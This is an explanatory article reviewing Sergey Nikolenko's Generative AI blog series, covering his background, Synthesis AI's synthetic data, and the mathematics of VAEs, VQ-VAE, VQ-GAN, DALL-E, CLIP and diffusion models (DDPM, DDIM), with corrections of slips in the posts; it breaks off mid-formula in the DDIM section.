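# Sergey Nikolenko's Generative AI Posts on the Synthesis AI Blog

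## The author, the blog and the plan of the series

A generative model is a machine learning model that learns the distribution of its data well enough to produce new examples, such as sentences, photographs or molecules. Chatbots and programs that turn a written description into a picture are both generative models. Between autumn 2022 and October 2023, Sergey Nikolenko, a Russian computer scientist, explained how such models work in the Generative AI series, nine posts on the blog of Synthesis AI, the company where he was Head of AI. The series consists of an overview and parts I to VIII. Most of it deals with images, but the last two posts turn to language models and to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Nikolenko means AI at or above human level across tasks. He followed them in 2025 with four posts on AI safety.

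### Nikolenko and Synthesis AI

Nikolenko came to machine learning from pure mathematics. According to *Sergey Nikolenko*, a faculty profile from Harbour.Space, one of the universities where he has taught, he specialised in algebra as an undergraduate. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2023) lists a Ph.D. from the St Petersburg branch of the Steklov Mathematical Institute in 2009 and a higher doctorate from St Petersburg State University in 2022. He has worked since 2008 at the Steklov, where he heads an AI laboratory. His papers include work on algebraic geometry, a widely used genome assembler and, over many years, the scheduling of packets in network switches. A few bear directly on the series. In 2020 he co-wrote papers on a variational autoencoder that recommends products and on adversarial autoencoders that design molecules, so he had done research with some of these models before he explained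 them in the series. Math-Net.Ru, a Russian index of mathematical papers, also lists him among the many co-authors of a 2022 article on trusted AI.

Nikolenko joined Synthesis AI in 2018 according to his CV, or in 2019 according to his home page. His monograph *Synthetic Data for Deep Learning*, published by Springer in 2021, is on the company's subject. In Russian he is better known as a teacher. He, Arthur Kadurin and Ekaterina Arkhangelskaya wrote the textbook *Deep Learning*, which its publisher, Piter, calls a bestseller. He also posts whole university courses on YouTube, including a three-semester machine learning course that he was teaching in St Petersburg while he wrote the series. According to Piter, he runs a Telegram channel and has twice been world champion at the quiz game "What? Where? When?".

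Synthesis AI sold synthetic data, meaning training images that software renders from 3D scenes. Training a vision model to find eyes in photographs takes thousands of photographs in which somebody has marked the eyes. Rendering removes that labour because the software placed the eyes and already has their coordinates. Synthesis AI's product menu offered rendered people for face verification, driver monitoring, gaze tracking in headsets and security cameras. An early post on the blog calls synthetic data "our main topic".

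The last post before the series, a case study on facial landmarks, shows the uses and limits of Synthesis AI's synthetic data. Nikolenko starts from a standard benchmark in which human annotators marked 68 points on each face. Reconstructing a head in 3D requires hundreds of points, too many to mark by hand on enough photographs to train a model. Synthesis AI could label up to 1,001 points on its rendered faces, and its researchers trained a network on these faces to predict 490 points. On the human-labelled benchmark, however, a plain model trained only on real photographs beat every version that used synthetic data. Nikolenko attributed this mainly to a mismatch between the two sets of points. Converting one set to the other narrowed the gap in performance but did not close it. In a postscript, Nikolenko says that the cover pictures were made with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that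 had just been released, and calls them a teaser for a new series.

Synthesis AI sells rendered images, and Stable Diffusion lets anyone get a realistic face by typing a prompt. At the end of the overview, *Generative AI Models in Image Generation*, Nikolenko considers whether there is still a reason to pay for a 3D scene. He argues that rendered data remains useful because generated images do not come with perfect labels and generative models for 3D objects were nowhere near production quality. He adds that demand for synthetic data was, if anything, rising, since large models need ever more data.

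Nikolenko's argument about labels is the stronger one. A face generated from the prompt "a smiling woman" comes with no record of where its 490 landmarks lie, and a model that finds them afterwards would itself need labelled data to train on. He gives no figures for his claim about rising demand, and his employer stood to gain from it. He does concede that generators might paint textures for 3D models or make rendered images look more like photographs. He refers to the company's business again in part IV of the series, where he introduces BLIP, a model of images and text, by saying that it uses "our local specialty: synthetic data". The synthetic data there consists of captions that a neural network wrote for photographs from the web, which is not the kind of data Synthesis AI sold. The example also slightly weakens the overview's argument about labels, because here a generative model supplies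 them, although they are loose and a second model has to filter them.

### A short history of image generation

The history in the overview begins with text. The naive Bayes classifier, from the 1960s, gives each topic a probability for every word and treats the words of a document as independent of one another once the topic is known. People used it to sort documents, but it can also generate text by picking a topic and drawing words at random according to that topic's probabilities. The resulting words fit the topic but have no grammar.

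Nothing so crude works for pictures. A one-megapixel colour photograph consists of about three million numbers, and a single pixel carries far less meaning than a single word. The first models that Nikolenko credits with generating images, PixelCNN and PixelRNN (2016), therefore dropped the assumption of independence. They are autoregressive, which means that they generate each element conditioned on all the elements before it:

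p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the pixels in a fixed order. The trouble is speed. A million pixels take a million runs of the network, one after another, since pixel number k has to wait for pixel number k−1. Nikolenko sets purely autoregressive models aside at this point, but the principle soon comes back. In *Generative AI II* (2023), the second numbered part, he describes systems that first compress an image to a grid of 32 by 32 codes and then generate only the codes in sequence. That makes 1,024 steps, roughly a thousandth of the work.

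Around 2017 the lead passed to generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced in 2014. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator G turns a vector of random numbers z into an image. The discriminator D receives an image and returns its estimate of the probability that the image is real. Training pulls the two in opposite directions on one quantity:

min over G, max over D:  E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

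Here x is a real image and E stands for an average. The discriminator raises the quantity by scoring real images near 1 and generated ones near 0, while the generator lowers it by producing images that the discriminator scores as real. The discriminator takes the place of a formula for a good picture. Because the target keeps changing throughout training, GANs are notoriously hard to train.

In the overview, Nikolenko credits the breakthrough to researchers at the chip company NVIDIA. Their ProGAN began training on tiny images and added layers for finer detail until it could generate faces of 1024 by 1024 pixels with few visible flaws. Their StyleGAN models then made it possible to combine the shape of a face from one image with the skin texture from another. Nikolenko classifies this as conditional generation, meaning generation controlled by some description. That stretches the term a little,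 because the standard StyleGAN accepts no description and a user can only mix the internal codes of different images.

Text prompts made it possible to control image generation by description. Nikolenko thinks the first model to do this well enough was DALL-E, which OpenAI presented in January 2021. It combines two components that recur in the rest of the series.

One of them is the autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to copy an image through a bottleneck. The encoder compresses the image from millions of numbers to a code of several hundred or a couple of thousand, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that code alone. The space of these codes is called the latent space. Because the code is too short to hold every pixel, the encoder learns to keep what matters most for rebuilding the image, and a direction in the latent space may correspond to something like the colour of a cat.

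Decoding a random code rarely produces a convincing new image, because the codes of real images fill only a small, oddly shaped part of the latent space, and a random code will almost certainly fall outside it. The overview gives two remedies. An adversarial autoencoder uses a discriminator, as in GANs, to push the codes towards a simple distribution. A variational autoencoder (VAE) maps each image to a distribution of codes, so the decoder learns to decode a whole region instead of isolated points. DALL-E uses a relative of the VAE whose codes come from a finite list, so an image is represented rather like a sentence.

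The other component is the Transformer, a network that OpenAI's GPT models had made famous for predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Its central operation, attention, uses three vectors that the network computes for each token: a query, a key and a value. The network takes dot products of one token's query with the keys of the others, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the values. The new vector for a pronoun can thus include information from the noun it stands for, even when the noun is far back in the text. DALL-E's Transformer reads the prompt and continues it with image codes, which the decoder turns into a picture. The picture is 256 by 256 pixels, as Nikolenko writes in *How DALL-E Creates AI-Generated Art*, the third numbered part; the overview mistakenly gives 512 by 512.

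The history ends with diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step, and Stable Diffusion, which does this in the latent space of an autoencoder. According to the technical essay *Generative modelling in latent space* (2025), most current generators of images, sound and video still extract a compact representation first and then generate within it.

### The plan and the dates

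Nikolenko states two aims in the series. In the post on DALL-E, he admits that the model already looks "hopelessly outdated" after two years, but says he wanted to explain "the how rather than the what" and that the ideas remain sound. *Variational Autoencoders (VAEs)*, the first numbered part, opens with the other aim, which is to show that "new ideas build on top of older ones", even though the field seems from outside to go through a new phase every couple of years. His evidence is that the VAE, an idea from 2013, supplies the encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion.

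The order of the posts follows from this. Each one explains a component that a later one needs, and by *Generative AI VI* he says he has all the Lego blocks and only has to fit them together. He meant that post to be the last, but he continued because so much had happened in AI during 2023 while he was writing.

Part II appeared on 21 March 2023. Events mentioned in the posts around it help date them. In part VI Nikolenko reports a court ruling of 23 July 2023, and in *Generative AI VII* he quotes a forecast as it stood on 18 September. He wrote in the first of his safety posts that the last post in the series, *Generative AI VIII*, dates from October 2023.

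| Post | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | autumn 2022 | History of image generation, basic concepts, the case for rendered data |
| Part I | between the overview and 21 March 2023 | Variational autoencoders |
| Part II | 21 March 2023 | Autoencoders whose codes come from a finite list |
| Part III | spring or summer 2023 | DALL-E |
| Part IV | spring or summer 2023 | CLIP and other models that map text and images into one space; searching video by text |
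| Part V | spring or summer 2023 | The mathematics of diffusion models |
| Part VI | between 23 July and 18 September 2023 | Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2, Midjourney and the disputes over AI art |
| Part VII | about 18 September 2023 | The language models of 2023 and forecasts of AGI |
| Part VIII | October 2023 | The dangers of AGI and research on alignment, that is, on making an AI system's goals match human values |

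Synthesis AI later offered the material as a book, also called *Generative AI*. Nikolenko's blurb reuses the opening lines of part I and lists much the same topics in a similar order, "ending with a chapter on AGI dangers and perspectives".

### Two missing posts

*image generation models* (2026), a survey of the field, sorts the breakthrough models into five groups: VAEs, GANs, normalizing flows, autoregressive and Transformer-based generators, and diffusion models. The series does not cover all of these groups fully. It mentions flows in passing in the first sentence of part I. GANs and Transformers come up repeatedly, but neither has a post of its own.

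The omission is easy to defend for GANs, because a series that leads up to Stable Diffusion can be brief about the method that diffusion displaced. Part V, *Generative AI V*, covers the history of GANs in one sentence, from Goodfellow's paper to the point where they "arguably ran out of steam" around StyleGAN 3. Still, a discriminator helps to train the autoencoder that Nikolenko places inside Stable Diffusion, and a newcomer who reaches it in part II has read only the overview's few lines on adversarial training. The landmark case study does not help much either. It describes a related use, in which a discriminator can make a network extract the same features from rendered and real images, and assumes that the reader knows the basic one.

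The lack of a post on Transformers is harder to excuse. The overview and parts II, III, IV, VI and VII all rely on them, but none of them explains how attention works. Nikolenko acknowledges the gap in part IV, where he says that he has no room to explain the version for images and that "maybe one day we will have a series about Transformers". Part VII has a paragraph on their spread from machine translation to nearly every other field, but it doesn't explain the mechanism either.

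Nikolenko did later write something like that series, but for readers who already know what a Transformer is. The posts discuss how to extend or replace it, and cover longer contexts, linear attention and Mamba (which process long sequences with less computation), Titans (a Google design from 31 December 2024 that adds a memory), and models trained to reason at length before they answer. The book looks like the better place to start, since its blurb lists Transformers as a separate topic, directly after variational autoencoders, though it does not mention GANs.

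## From autoencoders to DALL-E and CLIP

### The variational autoencoder

Part I returns to a problem from the overview, that the decoder of a plain autoencoder rarely turns a random code into a convincing image. This happens because training does not constrain where the codes lie. Nikolenko gives an argument for this in part II. If one applies any invertible transformation to a trained autoencoder's codes and undoes it just before the decoder, every reconstruction stays the same, although the codes may now be arranged completely differently. So there is no simple distribution from which one could draw codes and expect the decoder to produce convincing images.

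In a VAE, the encoder maps each image x to a Gaussian distribution of codes, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every coordinate. During training, the decoder has to reconstruct the image from a code z sampled from that Gaussian. If the loss measured only reconstruction error, the encoder could shrink every σ to almost zero or push the means so far apart that the Gaussians hardly overlap. Either way, the model would in effect become a plain autoencoder again. The loss therefore needs a second term that keeps each distribution close to a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

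Nikolenko then asks how to measure "close". One candidate is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖p), which is the average of log q − log p over samples from q. It is zero when q and p are equal and positive otherwise, but it is not symmetric, so one still has to choose between KL(q‖p) and KL(p‖q).

Probability theory settles the choice. Suppose that every image arises in two steps: draw z from a standard Gaussian p(z), then draw x from p(x|z), a Gaussian whose mean is the decoder's output f(z) and whose variance is a constant c. Training should make real images probable, that is, raise log p(x). For any z,

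log p(x) = log p(x, z) − log p(z|x)

The distribution p(z|x), which gives the codes that could have produced a given image, is too complicated to compute. The encoder's Gaussian q(z|x) stands in for it. Add and subtract log q(z|x) on the right and average over codes drawn from q. The left side does not contain z, so it stays as it was:

log p(x) = E[log p(x, z) − log q(z|x)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

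The KL term cannot be negative, so the average in front of it is a lower bound on log p(x). Raising this bound makes the images more probable, or brings q closer to the true p(z|x), or both. Since p(x, z) = p(x|z) · p(z), the bound splits into two parts, and with its sign reversed it becomes a loss to minimise:

loss = E[‖x − f(z)‖²] / 2c + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

up to a constant. This is the objective that Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced for the VAE. The squared error is the reconstruction term, and the KL term is the pull towards the standard Gaussian.

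The derivation also fixes the balance between the reconstruction error and the KL term. Nikolenko writes that the regularization coefficient is the inverse of the decoder's variance. That is right, up to a factor of two, if the coefficient multiplies the reconstruction error. But a regularization coefficient usually multiplies the KL term, and there it would be 2c, twice the variance.

Part I skips the exact formula for the KL term. For one coordinate it is

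KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

With mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, this gives ½ (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386), or about 0.82 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). The off-centre mean accounts for 0.5 of that and the narrowness of the distribution for 0.32. The order of the two distributions matters a good deal, since swapping them would give about 2.81 nats. The formula also penalises both very narrow distributions and distant means, because −ln σ² grows without limit as σ shrinks towards zero and μ² grows as the mean moves away from zero.

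One difficulty remains. The code z is a random draw, and backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each weight affects the loss, cannot pass through a draw. The reparametrization trick moves the randomness elsewhere. Draw u from a standard Gaussian and compute

z = μ + σ · u

The code has the same distribution as before, but it is now an ordinary function of μ and σ, with u as a fixed input. Its derivative is 1 with respect to μ and u with respect to σ. Kingma and Welling note that the gradient can be estimated without the trick, but that the usual estimate is too noisy to be practical. With the trick, they needed only one draw per image in batches of 100.

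Part I confuses the encoder and decoder for a few lines. Nikolenko correctly calls p(z|x) the encoder distribution and p(x|z) the decoder distribution, but he swaps the names in the next paragraph and a little later writes p(z|x) where he needs p(x|z). A careful reader can correct these mistakes, and Kingma and Welling also swap the words "encoder" and "decoder" in their section on experiments.

Nikolenko's other slip is the mathematical claim that p(x|z) times p(z) is a Gaussian because both factors are. Since z enters the first factor through f(z), the product is a Gaussian in x and z together only if the decoder f is linear (a constant shift is allowed), and a neural network isn't. If the product were Gaussian, the distribution of images p(x) would be Gaussian, which he has just ruled out. p(z|x) would be Gaussian too, so nobody would need to approximate it with a simpler distribution.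 He is still right that p(z|x) needs an approximation, and Kingma and Welling say the same of neural network decoders.

### VQ-VAE and the codebook

VAE codes are lists of real numbers. In Part II, Nikolenko argues for discrete symbols instead. His intuitive reason is that someone who asks for a black cat has a word in mind, not a number for its blackness. His practical reason, which seems to me the more important one in his account, is that autoregressive models such as GPT already predict the next symbol from a finite vocabulary very well and would be much harder to adapt to real-valued vectors.

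*Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced such a model from DeepMind, the vector-quantized VAE (VQ-VAE). It has a codebook, a finite list of learned vectors e₁, …, e_K. The encoder turns an image into a grid of vectors, and the model replaces each with the nearest vector in the codebook. For example, if the codebook holds (0, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 0), an encoder output of (0.8, 0.7) becomes (1, 1), and the decoder receives only (1, 1). Storing the image only requires recording which codebook entry each grid position uses.

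Rounding to the nearest vector blocks backpropagation because a tiny change in the encoder's output usually doesn't change the rounded vector. VQ-VAE gets around this by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the decoder's input, here (1, 1), and copying that gradient to the encoder's output, (0.8, 0.7). If the loss would fall with a decoder input further to the right, the encoder's output moves to the right, and after enough such steps it may round to (3, 0). The copied gradient is not the true gradient, and *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes it as biased but effective.

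The loss has three terms. Write z_e for the encoder's output, e for the codebook vector nearest to it, and sg[·] for "stop-gradient", an instruction to treat whatever is in the brackets as a constant during backpropagation:

loss = −log p(x|e) + ‖sg[z_e] − e‖² + β ‖z_e − sg[e]‖²

The reconstruction term, −log p(x|e), trains the decoder and, through the copied gradient, the encoder. The copied gradient bypasses the codebook, so the codebook term, ‖sg[z_e] − e‖², trains it by moving each codebook vector towards the encoder outputs that round to it. The commitment term, weighted by β, moves the encoder outputs towards the codebook. Nikolenko describes the combined effect as a kind of clustering. Van den Oord and colleagues explain more specifically that without the commitment term, the encoder's outputs can keep growing if the codebook trains too slowly to catch up. They set β to 0.25 and found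 that results did not vary for values between 0.1 and 2.0.

Part II does not explain why there is no KL term here. During this stage, the model assigns equal prior probability to all K codebook entries, and the encoder selects one with certainty. The KL divergence is therefore always log K, a constant that has no effect on training.

Nikolenko remarks that the original paper left out the minus sign in front of the likelihood and that countless blog posts have copied the mistake. He is right about the paper, where van den Oord and colleagues print the loss as log p(x|e) plus the two squared distances. Minimising this formula would train the decoder to make the real image improbable, while maximising it would drive the encoder's outputs away from the codebook. The surrounding text treats the first term as an ordinary reconstruction loss, so the missing sign is a misprint. Esser, Rombach and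 Ommer (2020), in *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, avoid the problem by using a squared error instead of the likelihood. They also tested β by accident. They had reported a value of 0.25, then discovered that a bug had left β out of the code and that all their models had trained with a weight of 1. The two-part treatment of the codebook is still standard, and *Generative Models* (2026) presents it in the same form.

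Part II has two smaller slips. It calls z_e the output of the decoder instead of the encoder, and it says that VQ-VAE predated Transformers, although the Transformer paper came out in June 2017 and the VQ-VAE paper that November. Van den Oord and colleagues generated their codes with PixelCNN, the autoregressive image model from the overview. PixelCNN was a reasonable choice for a 32 by 32 grid of codes, but the Transformer had already been published.

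VQ-VAE's discrete code performs slightly worse than a continuous one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, van den Oord and colleagues measured 4.67 bits per dimension for VQ-VAE and 4.51 for a continuous VAE of the same design, where lower is better. An earlier method for discrete codes reached 5.14, so VQ-VAE nearly closed the gap with continuous VAEs, although the paper's introduction describes their performance as equal.

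The serious arithmetical error in part II is in the size of a DALL-E code. Each code is a grid of 32 by 32 positions with 8,192 possible vectors at each, which Nikolenko says gives 2^40960 possible codes, or a little over 5 kilobytes per image. But 8,192 is 2^13, so each of the 1,024 positions takes 13 bits. That makes 2^13312 possible codes and 1,664 bytes per image. He probably swapped the base and the exponent, since 32^8192 equals 2^40960. An uncompressed colour image of 256 by 256 pixels takes 196,608 bytes, about 118 times as much as the code. His two conclusions still hold, because the number of possible codes far exceeds the number of atoms in the universe, which he puts below 2^300, and the compression ratio is about three times what his figure implies.

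### VQ-GAN

A Transformer compares every element of a sequence with every other, so doubling the length of the sequence roughly quadruples the computation. Generating images with one therefore requires short codes, which lose detail. In VQ-GAN, Esser and colleagues addressed this by replacing the squared error between pixels with a perceptual loss, which compares features that a separate, already trained network extracts from the original and the reconstruction. A blade of grass one pixel out of place then adds little to the loss. They also added a discriminator, as in GANs, that classifies small patches as real or reconstructed, which penalises blur. A Transformer then learns to generate the codes.

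VQ-GAN scored much better than DALL-E's autoencoder on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a common measure of image quality that compares the statistics of two sets of images. Its reconstructions of ImageNet photographs scored 4.98 with only 256 codes per image, while DALL-E's autoencoder scored 32.01 with 1,024 (lower is better). Esser and colleagues also varied how much of the image each code summarised while keeping the Transformer the same. When each code covered 8 by 8 pixels, the model produced faces with half a beard, but at 16 by 16 the faces were consistent. For larger pictures, such as the 1280 by 832 pixel landscape that part II reproduces, the Transformer slides a window across the grid of codes and attends only to the codes inside it.

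Nikolenko is too generous in saying that VQ-GAN "defined the state of the art for image generation" when it appeared. Esser and colleagues claim the state of the art only among autoregressive models, for generating images of a given ImageNet class. On a standard dataset of faces, VQ-GAN's FID was 9.6, worse than StyleGAN2's 3.8.

Codebooks have another weakness, which part II does not mention. The codebook term updates only the vectors that encoder outputs select, so an unselected vector may never improve. Adding vectors can therefore achieve little. *Scaling the Codebook Size of VQGAN to 100,000* (2024) reports that two versions of VQ-GAN gave their best reconstructions with 16,384 vectors, while a new version kept 99% of its 100,000 vectors in use.

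### DALL-E

In part III, Nikolenko calls the copied gradient "pretty ad hoc" and turns to the discrete VAE in DALL-E, which does not use it. For each position in the grid, the encoder outputs a probability for each of the 8,192 codebook entries. He compares this to a loaded die that the model rolls to choose an entry. Backpropagation cannot pass through the roll, the same problem as in the ordinary VAE, and the solution is again to move the randomness elsewhere.

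This takes two steps. Let π_i be the probability of entry i. For each entry, draw a random number u_i between 0 and 1, compute g_i = −log(−log u_i), and choose the entry with the largest value of

log π_i + g_i

This procedure, the Gumbel-Max trick, selects each entry with exactly the right probability. The name comes from the Gumbel distribution, which the numbers g_i follow. All the randomness now sits in these numbers, but choosing the largest value still blocks the gradient. The Gumbel-Softmax relaxation replaces the choice with a set of weights:

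y_i = exp((log π_i + g_i) / τ) / Σ_j exp((log π_j + g_j) / τ)

The decoder receives an average of all the codebook vectors with these weights. Lowering the temperature τ brings this average closer to a single vector. For two entries with values of 1.0 and 0.5, the weights are about 0.62 and 0.38 at τ = 1, and about 0.9997 and 0.0003 at τ = 1/16. In *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) recommend starting at a high temperature and gradually lowering it, because gradients become very noisy at low temperatures.

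Jang and colleagues published the Gumbel-Softmax relaxation a year before VQ-VAE, although Nikolenko presents it as the next step after VQ-VAE. Van den Oord and colleagues discuss it as one of the existing methods that had not caught up with continuous VAEs. The relaxation also doesn't explain the quality of the pictures. Esser and colleagues trained one VQ-GAN with Gumbel-Softmax and with DALL-E's grid and codebook size, and its reconstructions scored an FID of 1.49 against DALL-E's 32.01. The training data may explain some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from the perceptual loss and the discriminator, which DALL-E's autoencoder lacked.

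Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, trained DALL-E in two stages:

1. They trained the discrete VAE on images alone, lowering τ from 1 to 1/16 over the first 150,000 updates. The theory gives the KL term a weight of 1, but they raised it to 6.6 because the encoder then used more of the codebook. To their surprise, this also improved the reconstructions in the end.
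2. They froze the discrete VAE and trained a Transformer with 12 billion parameters on 250 million pairs of images and captions. Each pair became one sequence of up to 256 text tokens followed by 1,024 image codes, and the Transformer learned to predict the next element. Here they took the most probable code at each position, so the die of part III plays no role in this stage.

Nikolenko calls this an iterative process, although each stage runs only once. Ramesh and colleagues tried training everything together in early experiments but got no improvement.

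Part III also doesn't mention that Ramesh and colleagues usually generated 512 images for each caption and used CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text, to pick the best. This selection matters for judging the results. In their comparison with an earlier system, a majority of human judges found DALL-E's image more realistic 90% of the time. Nikolenko writes that DALL-E "seemed to have a rather deep understanding of our reality". Ramesh and colleagues are more cautious. They report that DALL-E sometimes put both animals in sweaters when asked for a baby hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, and that it did far worse than the best earlier system on a specialised set of bird photographs.

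### CLIP and BLIP

Nikolenko ends part III by saying that the next post, on CLIP, will be a brief detour from generation, though CLIP had already been used to help choose DALL-E's pictures. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, which map their inputs into the same latent space. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million captioned images from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021).

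Training takes N pairs at a time and computes the similarity s_ij of every image i with every caption j. The result is an N-by-N matrix with the true pairs on its diagonal. Each row then becomes a multiple-choice question, in which the model has to pick the right caption for image i out of all N:

loss for image i = −log [exp(a · s_ii) / Σ_j exp(a · s_ij)]

where a is a learned scale. Each column poses the reverse question, with one caption and N images, and the full loss is the average over rows and columns. Nikolenko describes the effect correctly as raising the diagonal and lowering everything else. He does not mention how large N was. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so the matrix had more than a billion entries and each image had 32,767 wrong captions to compete with the right one.

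Radford and colleagues had first tried a more obvious approach, a network that generates a caption from an image. According to Nikolenko, it recognised ImageNet classes no better than a simple baseline that predicts which words occur in the caption and ignores their order. They actually report a difference in speed, with the captioning network taking three times as long to learn as the baseline. Replacing word prediction in the baseline with the matching task made learning another four times as efficient, so matching was about twelve times as efficient as captioning. Nikolenko, like them, attributes the failure to the variety of text people write next to pictures. A model that has to predict the exact words spends much of its training on wording that reveals little about the image.

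Nikolenko also says that the encoders are Vision Transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat them as tokens. Three of the eight image encoders that Radford and colleagues trained were Vision Transformers, but the other five were ResNets, an older convolutional design.

Once text and images share a space, the model can classify images without any labelled examples. It encodes a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" for each class and picks the phrase nearest to the image. Radford and colleagues used this method to match the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on. The model can also search for the images nearest to a given phrase. Nikolenko spends the second half of part IV on extending this search to video. One of the first strong systems, CLIP4Clip, applies CLIP to a handful of evenly spaced frames and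 combines the results, and he suggests that choosing the frames better could be an easy improvement.

CLIP learns from the text that accompanies a picture, but that text often doesn't describe the picture. BLIP addresses this by generating synthetic captions and filtering out mismatched ones, whether synthetic or from the web. Li, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *BLIP* that, with 14 million images, the model ranked a correct caption first for 80.6% of test images when it used both methods, up from 78.4% with neither.

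## Diffusion models, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2

DALL-E generated 512 pictures with a Transformer and used CLIP to pick the best. The best-known generators of 2022 produced their pictures with diffusion models, the subject of part V.

### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually turns an image into noise. After training, it can start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until a new image remains. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed the idea in 2015, but the generated images took another five years to become competitive.

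Adding the noise involves no learning. Each step shrinks the image slightly and adds Gaussian noise:

x_t = √(1 − β_t) · x_{t−1} + √β_t · ε

Here x_0 is the original image, ε is fresh noise from a standard Gaussian, and β_t is a small number fixed in advance. The shrinking keeps the values from growing. If x_{t−1} has variance 1, the two parts of x_t contribute variances of 1 − β_t and β_t, so x_t also has variance 1.

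Nobody has to run these steps one by one. Write α_t for 1 − β_t. After two steps, the image has shrunk by a factor of √(α₁α₂), and the two doses of noise have merged into a single Gaussian with variance α₂(1 − α₁) + (1 − α₂) = 1 − α₁α₂. The same thing happens at every further step, so with ᾱ_t for the product α₁α₂…α_t,

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

This closed form gives any noise level in one calculation. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) trained DDPM, the model that made diffusion competitive, with 1,000 steps and β rising linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. Multiplying the thousand factors gives ᾱ of about 0.00004, whose square root is 0.0064, so about 0.6% of the original signal's amplitude remains at the end. The amplitude falls unevenly, to about 72% after 250 steps and 28% after 500. The end point is so close to pure noise that generation can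 start from a standard Gaussian.

Going backwards is easy for anyone who has the original image. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of x_{t−1} given both x_t and x_0 is another Gaussian, with mean

[√ᾱ_{t−1} · β_t · x_0 + √α_t · (1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) · x_t] / (1 − ᾱ_t)

and a variance that depends only on the schedule. During generation, however, there is no x_0. Many different images could have led to the same noisy x_t, and weighing them against one another would require the distribution of real images, which is exactly what the model is supposed to learn. A network therefore has to approximate the reverse step from x_t alone. (Part V gives its target as q(x_t|x_{t−1}), which is the forward step. Nikolenko means the reverse.)

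Training uses the same lower bound as the VAE, with the whole chain x₁, …, x_T in place of the code z. With its sign reversed, the bound splits into T + 1 terms:

loss = KL(q(x_T|x_0) ‖ p(x_T)) + Σ KL(q(x_{t−1}|x_t, x_0) ‖ p_θ(x_{t−1}|x_t)) − log p_θ(x_0|x_1)

where the sum runs from t = 2 to T and the loss is an average over the added noise. The first term compares the fully noised image with a standard Gaussian and contains nothing to train. Each term in the sum compares the network's reverse step with the step that knowledge of the original would allow, and during training the original is available. Both distributions are Gaussian, so each comparison has an exact formula. The last term covers the final step to the finished image.

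Nikolenko's derivation uses an argument from the VAE that does not quite apply to DDPM. He treats log p(x_0) as a constant and minimises a KL divergence with respect to q. That works for a VAE's encoder, but in DDPM q is fixed, and training changes the parameters of p, which also changes log p(x_0). Raising the bound is still valid because it remains a lower bound on log p(x_0) throughout training.

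### What DDPM changed

Ho and colleagues fixed the variances of the reverse steps as well, which reduces each term in the sum to a squared distance between two means. They then noticed that the target mean contains only one thing the network does not already have, the noise ε. So their network predicts the noise, and each term becomes

w_t · ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², with w_t = β_t² / (2σ_t² α_t (1 − ᾱ_t))

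where ε_θ is the network's prediction and σ_t² the variance of the reverse step. Finally, they dropped the weight w_t. What remains is a very simple procedure: take an image, pick a random step t, add the corresponding noise, and train the network to predict that noise.

Dropping the weight w_t lets the network concentrate on the harder, noisier cases. With σ_t² = β_t, one of the two settings they tried, w_t is about 0.27 at step 2 and 0.01 at step 100, and stays between roughly 0.005 and 0.01 from there on. The exact bound therefore puts much more weight on denoising images that are already almost clean.

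Nikolenko lists these changes but introduces another, the discrete decoder, with the words "finally and most importantly". The decoder is a formula for the last step that accounts for pixel values being whole numbers from 0 to 255. Ho and colleagues give it a much smaller role. They needed it to calculate proper likelihoods for discrete data, and their simplified loss replaces it with an approximation that reduces to the same squared error as at every other step. Nikolenko adds that one can substitute a different model at the last step, but Ho and colleagues mention a more powerful decoder only as future work.

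Their experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that the improvement came from combining noise prediction with the simplified loss. Under the exact bound, predicting the noise gave an FID of 13.51 and predicting the mean gave 13.22, so noise prediction alone did not help. With the simplified loss, noise prediction reached 3.17, while mean prediction became unstable. The exact bound gave slightly better likelihoods, at 3.70 bits per dimension against 3.75, which suggests that likelihood is a poor guide to how good the pictures look.

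Nikolenko calls the results comparable with the best GANs of the time. This is true on CIFAR-10, where a version of StyleGAN2 scored 3.26, but on 256 by 256 pixel photographs Ho and colleagues claim only to match ProGAN, which was then three years old.

### How DDIM skips steps

DDPM has to run its network 1,000 times in sequence for every image. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) estimates that generating 50,000 images of 256 by 256 pixels this way would take nearly 1,000 hours on one graphics card, or about 72 seconds per image.

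Their method, DDIM, relies on the fact that DDPM's loss depends only on how x_t relates to x_0, and not on how the noisy versions relate to one another. Many different processes share the same relation to x_0, so a trained DDPM network can serve all of them. The sampler first uses the predicted noise to estimate the finished image:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ) / √ᾱ_t

It then adds noise back to reach any earlier step s:

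x_s = √ᾱ_s · x̂_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_s − σ²) · ε_θ + σ · z

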